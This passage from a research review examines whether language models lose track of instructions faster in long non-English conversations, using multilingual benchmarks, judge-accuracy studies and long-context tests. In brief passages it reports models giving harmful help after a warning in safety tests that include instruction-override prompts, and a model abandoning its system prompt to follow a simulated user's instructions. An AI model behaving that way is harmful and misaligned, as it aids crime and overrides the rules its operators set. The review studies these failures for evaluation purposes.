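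Omnilingua-AudioMC has a similar mix of skills, and only 95 of its 354 conversations test whether a model keeps following instructions. The written versions are transcripts of natural speech, including hesitations and changes of mind, such as a user asking for "5 sticks of butter, make that 10, actually stick with 5". When the researchers couldn't make a conversation work in one language, they removed it from all ten languages.

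The transcripts show little sign of a gap in overall scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro met every criterion in 63.0% of English conversations, 65.5% of Chinese ones, 61.9% of Thai ones and 59.6% of Vietnamese ones. With 354 conversations, the standard error of each figure is about 2.6 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

The scores for instruction retention, the skill closest to adherence, vary more. The table shows the average share of criteria that the six models met.

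| Language | All four skills, text | Instruction retention, text | Instruction retention, speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.1% | 81.8% | 75.9% |
| Spanish | 83.2% | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| Vietnamese | 82.5% | 80.0% | 67.9% |
| Italian | 81.8% | 79.6% | 72.9% |
| Chinese | 82.6% | 78.1% | 68.3% |
| Russian | 82.3% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| French | 81.8% | 77.9% | 70.1% |
| German | 82.4% | 77.6% | 70.6% |
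| Japanese | 81.7% | 76.4% | 62.8% |
| Thai | 79.7% | 74.5% | 62.2% |

In text, English is about 1 point ahead of the average of the other languages across all four skills, but almost 4 points ahead on instruction retention. Poor memory probably doesn't fully explain this, because on the criteria about using earlier facts, German is 2 points ahead of English and Russian is level with it. Instruction retention has only 278 criteria, so a gap of 2 or 3 points in one language means little, but English is ahead of all nine other languages on this skill.

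This makes the benchmark weaker evidence against faster decay than it appears from the overall scores, because a gap that grew as fast as the one in Multi-IF would reach roughly this size after five turns.

A score from one turn can't show whether the gap was there from the start, but it limits how much more adherence could have decayed in the other languages than in English. If those languages didn't start ahead of English, their excess decay on instruction retention can't average more than about 4 points, or 7 in Thai. An excess of 4 points over five turns could still become a serious problem over 50.

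The limit also doesn't cover decay from a model copying its own mistakes, because the earlier assistant replies are fixed. Multi-IF includes the model's own replies, but its user follows a script, as *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) points out, and never reacts to what the model wrote. A real user might notice a broken rule and restate it, which could reduce decay in any language.

### Larger gaps in speech

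The gaps between languages grow when models receive the same conversations as speech instead of text. On instruction retention, the average English lead almost doubles, from about 4 points to 7. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 91.0% of the retention criteria in English text and 84.2% in Japanese text, but 81.3% in English speech and 65.1% in Japanese speech. The gap widens more for Meta's Muse-Spark 1.2, which met 86.3% in English text and 81.2% in Japanese text, but only 66.9% in English speech and 36.1% in Japanese speech.

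This isn't true of every model. Qwen3.8 Omni did almost as well overall in speech as in text, and its score for instruction retention in Thai was higher in speech (83.1%) than in text (76.3%).

Only the English conversations used human speech, but that doesn't seem to explain the gaps for the two models that lost most. When the English speech was synthetic, the share of conversations that met every criterion fell by only 0.3 points for Muse-Spark and rose by 0.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

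To see where the losses came from, the researchers replaced some of the audio with each model's own transcripts. Replacing the earlier user turns raised Muse-Spark's overall success rate by 20.1 points, while replacing only the latest turn raised it by 6.2. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gains were 5.7 and 2.8 points.

This could happen even if models didn't lose track of older turns. There are about four earlier user turns for each latest one, so a model that misheard every turn equally often would also gain more from a transcript of the earlier ones. Errors would then compound in a different way, because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to mishear something. The effect would be larger in a language the model understands less well, even if it remembered everything it had heard correctly.

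### Whether the gap shrinks in larger models

If languages differ mostly in starting level, the differences should shrink as models get better at following instructions in every language. *IFMTBench* gives the clearest evidence that this happens, because it changes only the language of the instructions.

In the Qwen3.5 models, the gap between instruction languages narrows mostly between 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. With one constraint, the relative difference between the best and worst language is 27% at 0.8 billion parameters, about 13% at 2 billion, and 5% at both 4 billion and 27 billion. With several constraints, the differences at the same four sizes are 54%, about 40%, 7% and 4%. The 0.8-billion and 2-billion models struggle to combine constraints in any language, and both score lowest in Korean.

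Measured in points, though, the gap between languages doesn't widen with more constraints. Averaged across models, the best and worst languages differ by 5.4 points with one constraint and 5.0 with several, whereas simple compounding would normally widen the gap. This is only weak evidence against compounding, because the researchers made each constraint easier when combining several, so the two sets of tasks aren't equally hard. The scoring also averages constraints on style and context instead of requiring the model to meet all of them. The benchmark doesn't include Hindi or Thai, and its seven languages all have plenty of training text.

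Omnilingua separately tested four open models, and their results fit the same pattern. In text, the two smaller models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral-Mini, met every criterion more often in English than in the other languages, by about 3 and 6 points on average. The two larger models, Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral-Small, did slightly worse in English.

The six main models don't fit it so well. On instruction retention in text, English leads the other languages by more than 5 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models, but by only about 1 point for Qwen3.5 Omni, the weakest. Better models may have closed the gap on simple requests but not on instructions from earlier in a conversation.

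The two views suggest different remedies. If the starting level is the problem, developers could improve long Hindi conversations by training models to follow single requests in Hindi more reliably. Raising the success rate for each rule from 90% to 93% would raise the rate for following three rules at once from 73% to 80%. Vasileva found few shortcuts in her English test. Asking models to plan their answers first didn't help, and letting them correct themselves or try five times let them handle only one or two more rules. If adherence decays faster in Hindi, training on single requests might not be enough, and developers would also need to train models on long Hindi conversations in which the rules continue to apply.

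## The view that measurement error produces much of the gap

More training in Hindi would help only if models actually follow rules less well in Hindi. Some of the gap could come from the tests instead. A translation can garble a rule, a rule can be harder in one language than in another, and a program or model judge can wrongly reject a reply. Nearly all the research on these errors uses single requests, so their effect over a conversation has to be worked out separately.

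### Errors in translated rules

Rules about capital letters make no sense in Chinese, which has none. Other rules still make sense after translation, but the program that checks them no longer works properly. If a Russian reply must contain the word for "book" five times, a program that counts only *kniga* would miss many natural uses, because the word becomes *knigu* or *knigi* depending on its role in the sentence. Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *IndicIFEval* that starting a reply with a required word is often ungrammatical or very unnatural in Indian languages, because their word order differs from that of English.

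In *Marco-Bench-MIF*, Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured how much translation matters. They adapted the 541 requests in IFEval for a test in 30 languages, including English. They translated the requests with Google Translate, had professional translators correct the results, and replaced names, places and topics with local ones. For Arabic, Chinese, Malay, Spanish and Yoruba, they also kept a machine-translated version for comparison.

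Their headline result is that machine translation understates accuracy by 7 to 22%, a figure that Jayakumar and colleagues repeat. But the effect is much smaller when averaged across their 25 models. The table combines their scores for individual rules and whole requests. English scores 76.2% on this combined measure.

| Language | Localized score | Gap with English (points) | Points lost with machine translation |
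|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3% | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Chinese | 65.8% | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| Arabic | 62.1% | 14.1 | 2.2 |
| Malay | 61.7% | 14.5 | −1.0 |
| Yoruba | 29.2% | 47.0 | 2.2 |

Machine translation would almost double the small gap in Spanish but make little difference to the large gaps in Arabic and Yoruba. In Malay, models did slightly better on the machine-translated requests. The effect on individual models varied more. On whole requests in Yoruba, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7.1 points lower with machine translation, while GPT-4o scored 5.1 points higher.

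The Spanish result is also odd. With machine translation, the share of individual rules that models followed was 7.8 points lower, but the share of requests in which they followed every rule was 1.3 points higher. The two scores can move in opposite directions, but a difference that large suggests a problem with one of them.

Careful localization doesn't remove every error either. In one Spanish example from Zeng and colleagues, the user asks for the whole answer in double quotation marks. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both appear to comply, but the paper lists both answers as wrong. In a Malay example, the user asks for a five-day itinerary for visiting a palace, and two models from different companies reply with four-line poems about islands. A mix-up between prompts seems more likely than Zeng and colleagues' suggestion that the models have overfitted to Malay literature.

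### Rules that exist in only one language

Even with perfect translation and grading, a gap can come from the choice of rules. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz et al., 2025) drops rules about word counts and letter case from its Japanese test, and adds new rules that apply only to French, Spanish or Japanese. One bans katakana, a Japanese script used mostly for foreign words. Another requires the letter "ñ" to appear an exact number of times in Spanish.

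The eight models tested, all from 2024, did very badly on some of these rules. They avoided katakana 14.3% of the time when told not to use it, and never got the number of "ñ"s right. The ten rules with the lowest scores each applied to only one language.

Rules specific to Japanese account for much of the apparent gap between English and Japanese. OpenAI's o1 scored 86.7% in English and 75.7% in Japanese, a gap of 11 points. Without those rules, its Japanese score was 84.8%, which leaves a gap of 2 points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap shrinks from 11 points to 7. The English scores come from a different set of requests, so the remaining gaps are approximate.

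The katakana failures are real errors that a Japanese user would notice. But English has no equivalent rule, so we can't use them to decide whether a model follows the *same* instructions less well in Japanese.

In *XIFBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead excluded any rule that depends on the properties of a language. They translated 558 English requests into Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. A model judge then answered the same yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether every section has at most two sentences.

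With these rules, the gap almost disappeared for the best models. GPT-4o met 93.6% of the requirements in English, 92.8% in Hindi and 90.8% in Swahili, though the judge was an earlier version of GPT-4o and may have favoured it. Weaker models still had large gaps. Qwen2.5-72B met 90.5% in English, 82.3% in Hindi and only 40.9% in Swahili. Grading errors are unlikely to explain the nearly 50-point drop between English and Swahili.

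### How judge accuracy varies by language

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compares a model judge with human annotators in ten languages. Government AI institutes ran the project, led by Singapore with partners including Japan, Kenya, France and Canada. They translated over 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The prompts tested whether the models would help with crimes, violations of privacy or intellectual property, and attempts to override their instructions. A third model, and then human annotators, judged whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.

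The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English and Kiswahili, they disagreed on 5% or less. So disagreement was not simply higher in languages with less training text. Most often, the judge and the annotators disagreed when the judge accepted a reply that began with a warning but then gave harmful help.

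The Japanese results also show that the judge was too lenient. On one set of 400 prompts, annotators found 81 unacceptable replies from one model, and the judge caught only 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. It never rejected a reply that the annotators accepted, so its errors raised the two models' acceptability scores by about 10 and 5 points.

The judge made the models look safer in Japanese than they were, which counts against the view that measurement error produces the gap. If the judge was more accurate in English, its errors would have hidden part of the gap. When people graded the replies, most languages were still slightly behind English, and over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the replies.

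The human labels have problems too. The Japanese team notes that annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them agree with it more often. For Korean, four reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds on a second reading.

Model judges seem to agree with people more often when they answer narrow questions. In *XIFBench*, GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers matched people's 95.8% of the time in English, 95.4% in Hindi and 92.3% in Swahili. When it gave each reply a single score out of ten, agreement fell to between 55% and 70%, depending on the language. The comparison used only 60 replies per language, so the small differences between languages could be due to chance.

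Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, are more pessimistic. They gave five LLM judges the same correct answers in up to 20 languages per task and checked whether the verdicts matched across languages. The average Fleiss' kappa was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Consistency was especially poor in low-resource languages.

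A judge can have a low kappa even when its verdicts in two languages almost always match. On one set of reading questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the correct answers but had a kappa of 0.14. At that acceptance rate, its verdicts in two languages would match about 95% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.14 means they matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o made more serious errors on maths problems, where it rejected 15% of correct answers. Every answer was correct, so the test doesn't measure how often the judges would accept a bad one.

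Newer results are mixed. *M-GATE* (2026) compares three model judges with three people on a five-point scale and finds no less agreement between them in low-resource languages than in others. On average, the judges' scores matched the human scores in low-resource languages but were about 0.3 points lower in better-resourced ones. That bias, too, would make a gap look smaller. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges usually agreed with people more than 85% of the time on whether a model had complied or refused, but agreed notably less often in Igbo.

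Researchers often don't check their judges this carefully. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers and finds that researchers tend to trust judges too much and typically use only one.

### Which errors can look like faster decay

An error in the score at turn 1 doesn't necessarily affect excess decay. What matters is how the error changes during the conversation.

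Suppose true adherence falls from 90% at turn 1 to 70% at turn T in both English and language L, so the true excess decay is zero. Suppose also that the English scores are accurate. The table uses invented error rates to show how different measurement errors in language L would affect the results.

| Error in language L | Turn 1 | Turn T | Measured decay | Measured excess decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
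| No error | 90% | 70% | 20 | 0 |
| Score is 8 points too low at every turn | 82% | 62% | 20 | 0 |
| Judge rejects 10% of good replies and accepts 10% of bad ones | 82% | 66% | 16 | −4 |
| Judge rejects 5% of good replies at turn 1, but 15% at turn T because replies are longer | 85.5% | 59.5% | 26 | +6 |
| Program rejects good replies that mix languages: none at turn 1, 10% at turn T | 90% | 63% | 27 | +7 |

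A constant error of 8 points cancels out when we subtract one turn's score from the other's, but it inflates the starting gap and slightly lowers the retention ratio, from 0.78 to 0.76.

But a judge's errors usually don't change scores by a constant number of points. As in *SEQUOR*, a steady error rate makes decay look smaller. If the judge wrongly rejects a share *r* of good replies and wrongly accepts a share *w* of bad ones, measured decay is (1 − *r* − *w*) times true decay. If judges are worse in Hindi than in English but don't get worse as the conversation continues, they will tend to hide faster decay in Hindi. A badly translated rule that no reply can pass also tends to hide it, because a score that starts at zero can't fall.

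Measurement error can create excess decay only if it grows during the conversation and grows more in language L than in English. Longer replies could cause this, but they could also have the opposite effect. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) gave a small model judge pairs of replies in which one was the other with repeated sentences added. The judge preferred the padded reply in 7.5% of comparisons in English and 25% in Hindi. A judge like that could be too generous to long Hindi replies late in a conversation, which would hide decay. The test used only ten original replies per language, so the difference may not replicate.

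Language mixing could also contribute to the gap. In the joint exercise, one model answered Farsi prompts in English 35% of the time. A program that checks for a Farsi keyword will fail an English reply even if it contains the keyword's English translation. Answering in English may also be a mistake, but it's a different one from forgetting the keyword. If mixing becomes more common in later turns, the program will record it as decay. When a model plays the user, its mistakes can also build up over the conversation.

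### Small errors and accumulating rules

Measurement error also grows when a test adds rules and counts only replies that satisfy all of them. Suppose a model follows each rule 90% of the time at every turn, in both English and language L. The checker is accurate in English but wrongly fails 5% of the rules that the model follows in L.

With one rule, the scores are 90% in English and 85.5% in language L. With three independent rules, they are 72.9% and 62.5%. The score falls by 17.1 points in English and 23.0 in language L, which looks like excess decay of 5.9 points. If we scored each rule separately, excess decay would be zero.

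This could explain much of the result in Multi-IF. Only half of its score is all-or-nothing. If its conversations go from about 1.5 rules to 3.5, as assumed earlier, a 5% error would produce excess decay of about 2.5 points, the same as the average for the six languages other than Russian. It would also produce a starting gap of about 5 points, close to those languages' average of 4.6 at turn 1.

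The 5% figure is hypothetical, and real differences between languages would compound in the same way. So we can't tell from the Multi-IF scores whether the model broke the rules more often or the checker made more mistakes. Checker error could explain the large fall in Russian only if the error rate were higher or the errors were concentrated in the rules added later.

### What remains after native speakers check the test

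If measurement error produced most of the gap, careful checking should remove most of it. Jayakumar and colleagues replaced or removed IFEval requests that would translate badly, then had native speakers check the translations in 14 Indian languages. They compared models on the 321 requests that passed in every language. Their program for checking replies used tools designed to split Indian languages into words and sentences.

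A gap remained. The table shows the share of requests for which each model followed every rule.

| Model | English | Hindi | Sanskrit | Average of 14 Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 91.0% | 86.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 92.8% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.3% | 89.7% | 79.4% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.9% | 88.8% | 70.1% | 79.8% |

GPT-5's 2-point gap in Hindi could be chance, but all four models score lower in every Indian language than in English. Smaller models have much larger gaps. Llama 3.1 8B scores 81.6% in English and averages 38.2% in the Indian languages.

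Some of this could still be measurement error, because the native speakers checked the requests but not the program's scoring. Models were good at avoiding forbidden keywords but bad at including required ones. Jayakumar and colleagues think this is because models struggle to produce the exact form of a word. But a program that matches only one form of each keyword would give the same pattern, since it would miss inflected forms and so wrongly fail a model that used a required keyword and wrongly pass one that used a banned keyword.

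That explanation doesn't account for the gap on requests written in an Indian language that call for a reply in English. The program has no Hindi word endings to process in these replies, but Hindi's gap is largest here, averaging 28 points across models, compared with 11 to 16 for other types of rule. At least part of the gap therefore seems to come from how models handle the request.

This is good evidence that the starting gap is partly real, although the gap may be only a few points for the best models in Hindi. It is weak evidence about decay, because every request in the test is a single turn. Native speakers would need to grade replies from both early and late turns to find out whether grading errors grow during a conversation.

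## Whether longer contexts weaken instructions more in some languages

If native speakers graded both early and late replies and adherence still fell faster in Hindi than in English, the most obvious cause would be length. The same conversation usually takes more tokens in Hindi, so an early rule ends up further back. People who expect faster decay outside English think a given distance weakens the rule more in languages with less training text, while people who think languages differ only in starting level expect it to weaken the rule about equally in all of them.

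The evidence is indirect because the main studies of instruction adherence in long conversations are in English, and the multilingual long-context tests use documents instead of conversations.

### Attention decay

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it weighs all the earlier ones, giving some much more weight than others. Many parallel components, called attention heads, do this weighing. Within each head, the weights add up to 1, so the sum of the weights on the system prompt is the share of that head's attention that goes to the instructions. Any extra attention to the dialogue leaves less for the instructions.

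Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, suggested that instructions lose their effect because this share shrinks, which they call "attention decay". To measure how long instructions last, they had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy played the user and the other was the assistant under test, each with its own system prompt. The 100 prompts included "Always reply in French", and each came with a short program that scored replies from 0 to 1.

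After each conversation, Li and colleagues went back to every turn, swapped the user's message for a fixed question such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and had the assistant answer again. These answers weren't added to the conversation, so they couldn't make the assistant more or less likely to follow its instructions.

In 200 eight-turn conversations with another copy of itself playing the user, Llama 2 70B followed its system prompt less and less. It also began to follow the simulated user's instructions, which it had never seen. For example, an assistant told to speak French would tend to speak less French and become more joyful if the simulated user had been told to be joyful. The researchers also checked that the drift didn't depend on the simulated user having its own instructions.

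They then measured attention in a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, over 12 conversations. In the attention head they plotted, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost level while the assistant wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

Adherence and attention both fell, but Li and colleagues call this "merely the co-occurrence" of the two. They measured adherence in two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5, but attention in only one head of a third model. The assistant also tended to adopt the user's instructions, which suggests that models may instead be imitating whatever is in the conversation, including their own lapses. Imitation could make adherence fall even if attention to the system prompt stayed constant.

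Their mathematical account doesn't settle the matter either. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. Under simplifying assumptions, Li and colleagues prove that the model's own replies stay within the narrow cone of directions set by the system prompt, while the user's text widens the cone. If the user's tokens point in random directions, the cone almost certainly covers every direction once the number of those tokens reaches about four times the length of each list. Llama 2 70B uses 8,192 numbers per token, so covering every direction would take about 33,000 user tokens, eight times what the model can take in at once. The cone could widen a good deal before then, but the proof doesn't show how much that would weaken an instruction.

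Changing the attention directly gives better evidence. Their method, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention to a power *k* between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.8, a share of 5% becomes about 9%. Llama 2 70B then followed its system prompt more closely, but was somewhat less accurate on a test of general knowledge. This suggests that attention to the prompt affects adherence, but not that fading attention causes decay, because the method increases attention to the prompt at every turn, including the first. If fading attention were the main problem, we would expect the method to help most in later turns. Instead, it worked best early in the conversation, and repeating the system prompt worked better in later turns.

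These models are now very old, and newer ones follow English instructions for much longer. In Zhu and Yuan's tests, the average score barely fell by turn 12, and models that broke a rule could usually still restate it if asked. Attention decay could still be why they broke it, because asking about a rule directs the model's attention back to it. For example, a model could recite "never use bullet points" when asked but still use them when comparing two phones.

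### The token premium

If attention does fade with length, languages that need more tokens for the same text could be at a disadvantage. A language's token premium is the ratio of the number of tokens a text takes in that language to the number its English equivalent takes. The premium arises because the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a limited vocabulary that usually favours English. A common English word is often a single token, while a Tamil word may break into several.

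The premium depends heavily on the tokenizer. Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *One ruler to measure them all*, found that one Tamil document took 42,124 tokens with Gemini's tokenizer but 103,990 with Qwen's. Another Tamil text took 128,000 tokens with an older OpenAI tokenizer and 33,249 with the one for its o-series models. Each comparison uses a single Tamil text, so it doesn't give the premium over English. But if the two OpenAI tokenizers need about the same number of tokens for English, the premium for Tamil fell almost fourfold. Premiums measured on older models can therefore be badly out of date.

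A higher premium doesn't necessarily dilute an instruction. Suppose a model spreads its attention evenly over all tokens and language L has a premium of 2. Suppose also that a 300-token system prompt comes before a dialogue that would take 4,000 tokens in English.

| Language of the prompt and dialogue | Prompt (tokens) | Dialogue (tokens) | Prompt's share of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in English | 300 | 4,000 | 7.0% |
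| Prompt in English, dialogue in L | 300 | 8,000 | 3.6% |
| Both in L | 600 | 8,000 | 7.0% |

The extra tokens that some languages need reduce the prompt's share of the context only when the prompt and the dialogue are in different languages. This could happen when a developer writes an English system prompt for an app that people use in Hindi. If a Hindi speaker gives the rule in Hindi, both the rule and the conversation take more tokens, and the rule's share of the context stays the same.

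In the mixed case, with a premium of 2, an English prompt has the same share of the context after 10 turns in language L as after 20 turns in English. If adherence depended only on that share, it would decay twice as fast per turn in L.

Real attention doesn't spread evenly, however. In the head that Li and colleagues plotted, the prompt's share of attention dropped between turns but hardly changed within a reply, no matter how many tokens the reply added. If attention generally behaves like that, a Hindi reply with twice as many tokens as an English one would do little extra harm, and the premium would matter much less than in the table.

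The premium also makes the whole conversation longer, even when everything is in one language. The 50-turn English conversations with one rule in *SEQUOR* averaged about 41,000 tokens. With a premium of 2, they would take 82,000 tokens, which most current models can accept. With a premium of 4, they would take 164,000, which exceeds a 128,000-token window, so the rule itself might be cut.

### Long documents in 26 languages

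Models could be worse at using long contexts in some languages even when the number of tokens is the same. Kim and colleagues tested this with the ONERULER benchmark, which covers 26 languages at context lengths of 8,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

Most of its tasks hide a "needle", such as a sentence giving the magic number for a particular word, in a long book and then ask for that number after the book. Some versions hide several needles. In one, the requested number is missing, so the prompt tells the model to answer "none" if the number isn't there. Two other tasks ask for the ten most common words in a long list. Native speakers translated the instructions. Six models took the full test. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the strongest, and all six are now well behind the best current models.

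The main result supports the view that length does more harm in some languages. Kim and colleagues compared the five languages with the largest Wikipedias to the five with the smallest. The accuracy gap between the two groups grew from 11 points at 8,000 tokens to 34 at 128,000. According to the paper's text, these figures cover the whole benchmark, but according to the graph's caption, they cover only the single-needle task. If we treat length like turns in a conversation, the excess decay is 23 points, about twice the largest figure in Multi-IF.

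The group with the smallest Wikipedias was Danish, Tamil, Hindi, Swahili and Sesotho. Danish is an outlier in this group, since no Germanic language ranked in the bottom ten on the needle tasks. If Danish did as well as the top five, the other four languages would be about 43 points behind the top five at 128,000 tokens.

The token premium can't explain this gap, because the models received the same number of tokens in every language. A Tamil document therefore contained less text than an English one, yet the models found the number in it less often. Kim and colleagues also repeated the test with the same text for every model, whatever its tokenizer, and the gap still widened.

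Kim and colleagues suspect that the cause is training. Developers often train a model on shorter texts first, then extend its context window by training it on longer ones. If the longer texts include little Tamil or Swahili, the model may not learn to use long contexts as well in those languages. This is plausible, but they offer it as speculation and did not train any models to test it.

The amount of text available in a language also poorly predicts model accuracy in that language. At the two longest lengths, Polish came first on the needle tasks with 88% accuracy, and English came sixth with 83.9%. Chinese came fourth from last with 62.1%, although it has about nine times as many Wikipedia articles as Hindi.

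Polish's lead over English could come mostly from one model. At 128,000 tokens, o3-mini-high scored 92% in Polish but only 67% in English. Averaged over six models, that difference contributes about 4 points, roughly the size of the lead. This model often answered "none" when the number was there. Other models did too, and adding the option to answer "none" lowered average accuracy on the single-needle task by 32 points at 128,000 tokens. The published results don't break down that drop by language, so some of the widening gap could come from models wrongly answering "none" more often in Tamil than in English.

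The books also differ between languages. Models searched *Little Women* in English, *War and Peace* in Russian and a collection of Lu Xun's stories in Chinese. According to the paper's list, nine of the 26 books have fewer than 128,000 tokens, so it isn't clear how they filled the longest prompts. These differences make the ranking of individual languages unreliable, but they are less likely to explain a gap that more than triples as prompts get longer.

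### Mixing languages

The dilution example suggests that an English system prompt would lose influence faster in a Hindi conversation than a Hindi one. However, tests that mix languages give some reason to prefer the English prompt.

Kim and colleagues tested instructions written in a different language from the book and the needle. With a Korean book of 128,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 61% to 78% when the instructions were in English instead of Korean. With an English book of 64,000 tokens, switching the instructions from English to Korean lowered accuracy from 91% to 71%. Models seem to understand English instructions better, which could offset some dilution. But the question in these prompts comes right after the book, so the results don't show how well models keep following an English instruction that appears only at the start.

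An earlier test, *Multilingual Needle in a Haystack* (Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues, 2024), is closer to that situation. It hid a passage containing the answer to an English question among irrelevant passages, and tested four small models in seven languages with up to 32,000 tokens. Accuracy fell sharply when the answer passage was in Chinese or Arabic and the irrelevant passages were in English. The language of the irrelevant passages made little difference when the answer passage was in English.

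By analogy, an English rule shouldn't be much harder to find in an Arabic conversation than in an English one with the same number of tokens. But the Arabic conversation could have more tokens, and this test doesn't measure the effect of the extra length. Models in the test also did best when the important passage was at the start or end of the context. A system prompt is always at the start, so it has an advantage over a rule the user gives halfway through.

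### Reasoning over parallel texts

Hengle's team later built a harder test, MLRBench, with the same content in seven languages and lengths up to 128,000 tokens (*Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?*, Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025). They scattered the sentences of short stories among irrelevant passages and asked models questions about the stories. In one story, people carry a football from room to room, and the model has to work out where it was before it reached the garden. Other questions require the model to count things or recognise that the story doesn't give a definite answer.

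The researchers tested only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They conclude that its accuracy degrades more in languages further from English, but their averages don't support this. The table uses their figures for prompts without a separate search step, and the drops in accuracy and the ratios are calculated from those figures.

| Language | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens or more | Fall (points) | Retention ratio |
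|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.2% | 43.1% | 13.1 | 77% |
| Hindi | 45.5% | 35.5% | 10.0 | 78% |
| Arabic | 41.1% | 32.2% | 8.9 | 78% |
| Vietnamese | 41.0% | 32.2% | 8.8 | 79% |
| Chinese | 35.5% | 27.4% | 8.1 | 77% |
| Spanish | 46.6% | 41.4% | 5.2 | 89% |
| German | 42.2% | 40.8% | 1.4 | 97% |

English loses the most points, and no other language loses a noticeably larger proportion of its starting score. This is what we would expect if languages differed in starting level but not in how much they suffer from length. (The first German figure is probably too low, since another table in the paper implies an average of about 49% for German between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens.)

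Guessing may hide some of the drop in accuracy in the weaker languages. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is right half the time, so a low score on them can't fall much further. English holds up best on questions that ask for a single stated fact, which are harder to guess. When the prompt included worked examples, accuracy on these questions fell from 69% at 16,000 tokens to 62% at 128,000 in English, from 37% to 30% in Hindi and from 40% to 18% in Arabic. English also kept the largest proportion of its score when the model reasoned step by step. But each language had only 500 questions across seven tasks, so any of these figures could be off by several points.

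Faulty translation could also hide the effect of length. The researchers ran each sentence through Google Translate separately and did not have people check the results. In their own Spanish example, "Daniel picked up the football there" becomes a sentence about learning to play football there. In the Chinese version of the same story, Mary's name changes halfway through from 梨花 to 丽华. A model can't keep track of Mary if she appears to be two people. Errors like these lower the score at every length, which leaves less room for it to fall as the text gets longer.

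MLRBench's and ONERULER's results may differ partly because the benchmarks cover different languages. Hindi has the smallest Wikipedia of the seven languages in MLRBench, while ONERULER also includes Swahili and Sesotho, whose Wikipedias are much smaller. Both benchmarks tested Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference.

### Newer models

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MGAL*, tested 12 models from 2025, including GPT-5, on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. The versions match sentence by sentence, so each model reads the same content in every language, even when the number of tokens differs. This is closer to a real conversation than a comparison that fixes the number of tokens.

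On multiple-choice questions about a single paragraph in reports averaging about 24,000 tokens, GPT-5 did almost equally well in all six languages. Its scores ranged from 77.5% in Russian to 82.3% in French, with English at 81.3%. Smaller models had larger gaps, with Gemma 3 27B scoring 72.3% in English and 59.8% in Russian. The models needed the reports to answer well. Without them, their average accuracy fell from 73% to 31%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

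These results suggest that the best models of 2025 could find facts in fairly long documents about equally well in major languages. Kim and colleagues had also found smaller differences between languages in larger models. But Li and colleagues don't break down the scores by both language and length, so we can't tell whether the gaps widen as documents get longer. Their six languages all have plenty of available text, so we can learn little from the results about Hindi and nothing about Swahili.

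One of their experiments comes closer to testing instruction adherence. The models had to fill blanks in a report by choosing from a list of sentences. The instructions and the list normally came at the end. When the researchers moved the instructions earlier, accuracy improved for blanks near the instructions and fell for distant ones, so distance still matters in newer models. However, the instructions described a single task, not a rule that had to hold over many replies.

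### Finding a fact and obeying a rule

A model can't reliably follow a rule it can't find in its context. So if a model has trouble finding facts in long Swahili texts, it will probably also have trouble following rules given early in long Swahili conversations. But we can't estimate how much adherence differs between languages from needle tests, which measure whether a model can find a fact inserted into a long text.

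Following an earlier instruction is in some ways harder than passing a needle test. A needle test ends with a question about the needle, which identifies what the model has to find. If bullet points are banned at turn 1 and a user asks for the pros and cons of two phones at turn 20, the request contains no reminder of the ban. The model also has to follow the rule throughout its reply, while a needle test requires only a number. A model could therefore do equally well on needle tests in Hindi and English and still fail to apply rules more often in Hindi.

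In other ways, following a rule is easier than finding a needle. A needle appears once, in the middle of unrelated text. But when a model has been following a rule against bullet points, each earlier reply is another example of a reply without them. These examples may help the model keep following the rule even if it attends only weakly to the rule itself.

Conversations are also usually much shorter than the documents in these tests. The *SEQUOR* conversations averaged about 800 tokens per turn. At that rate, an English conversation would reach 8,000 tokens, the shortest length in ONERULER, at around turn 10, 32,000 at around turn 39, and 128,000 at around turn 156. A conversation in a language with a token premium of 2 would reach these lengths in half as many turns. The widening gap in ONERULER is therefore most relevant to very long conversations, or to ones where the user pastes in long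 documents.

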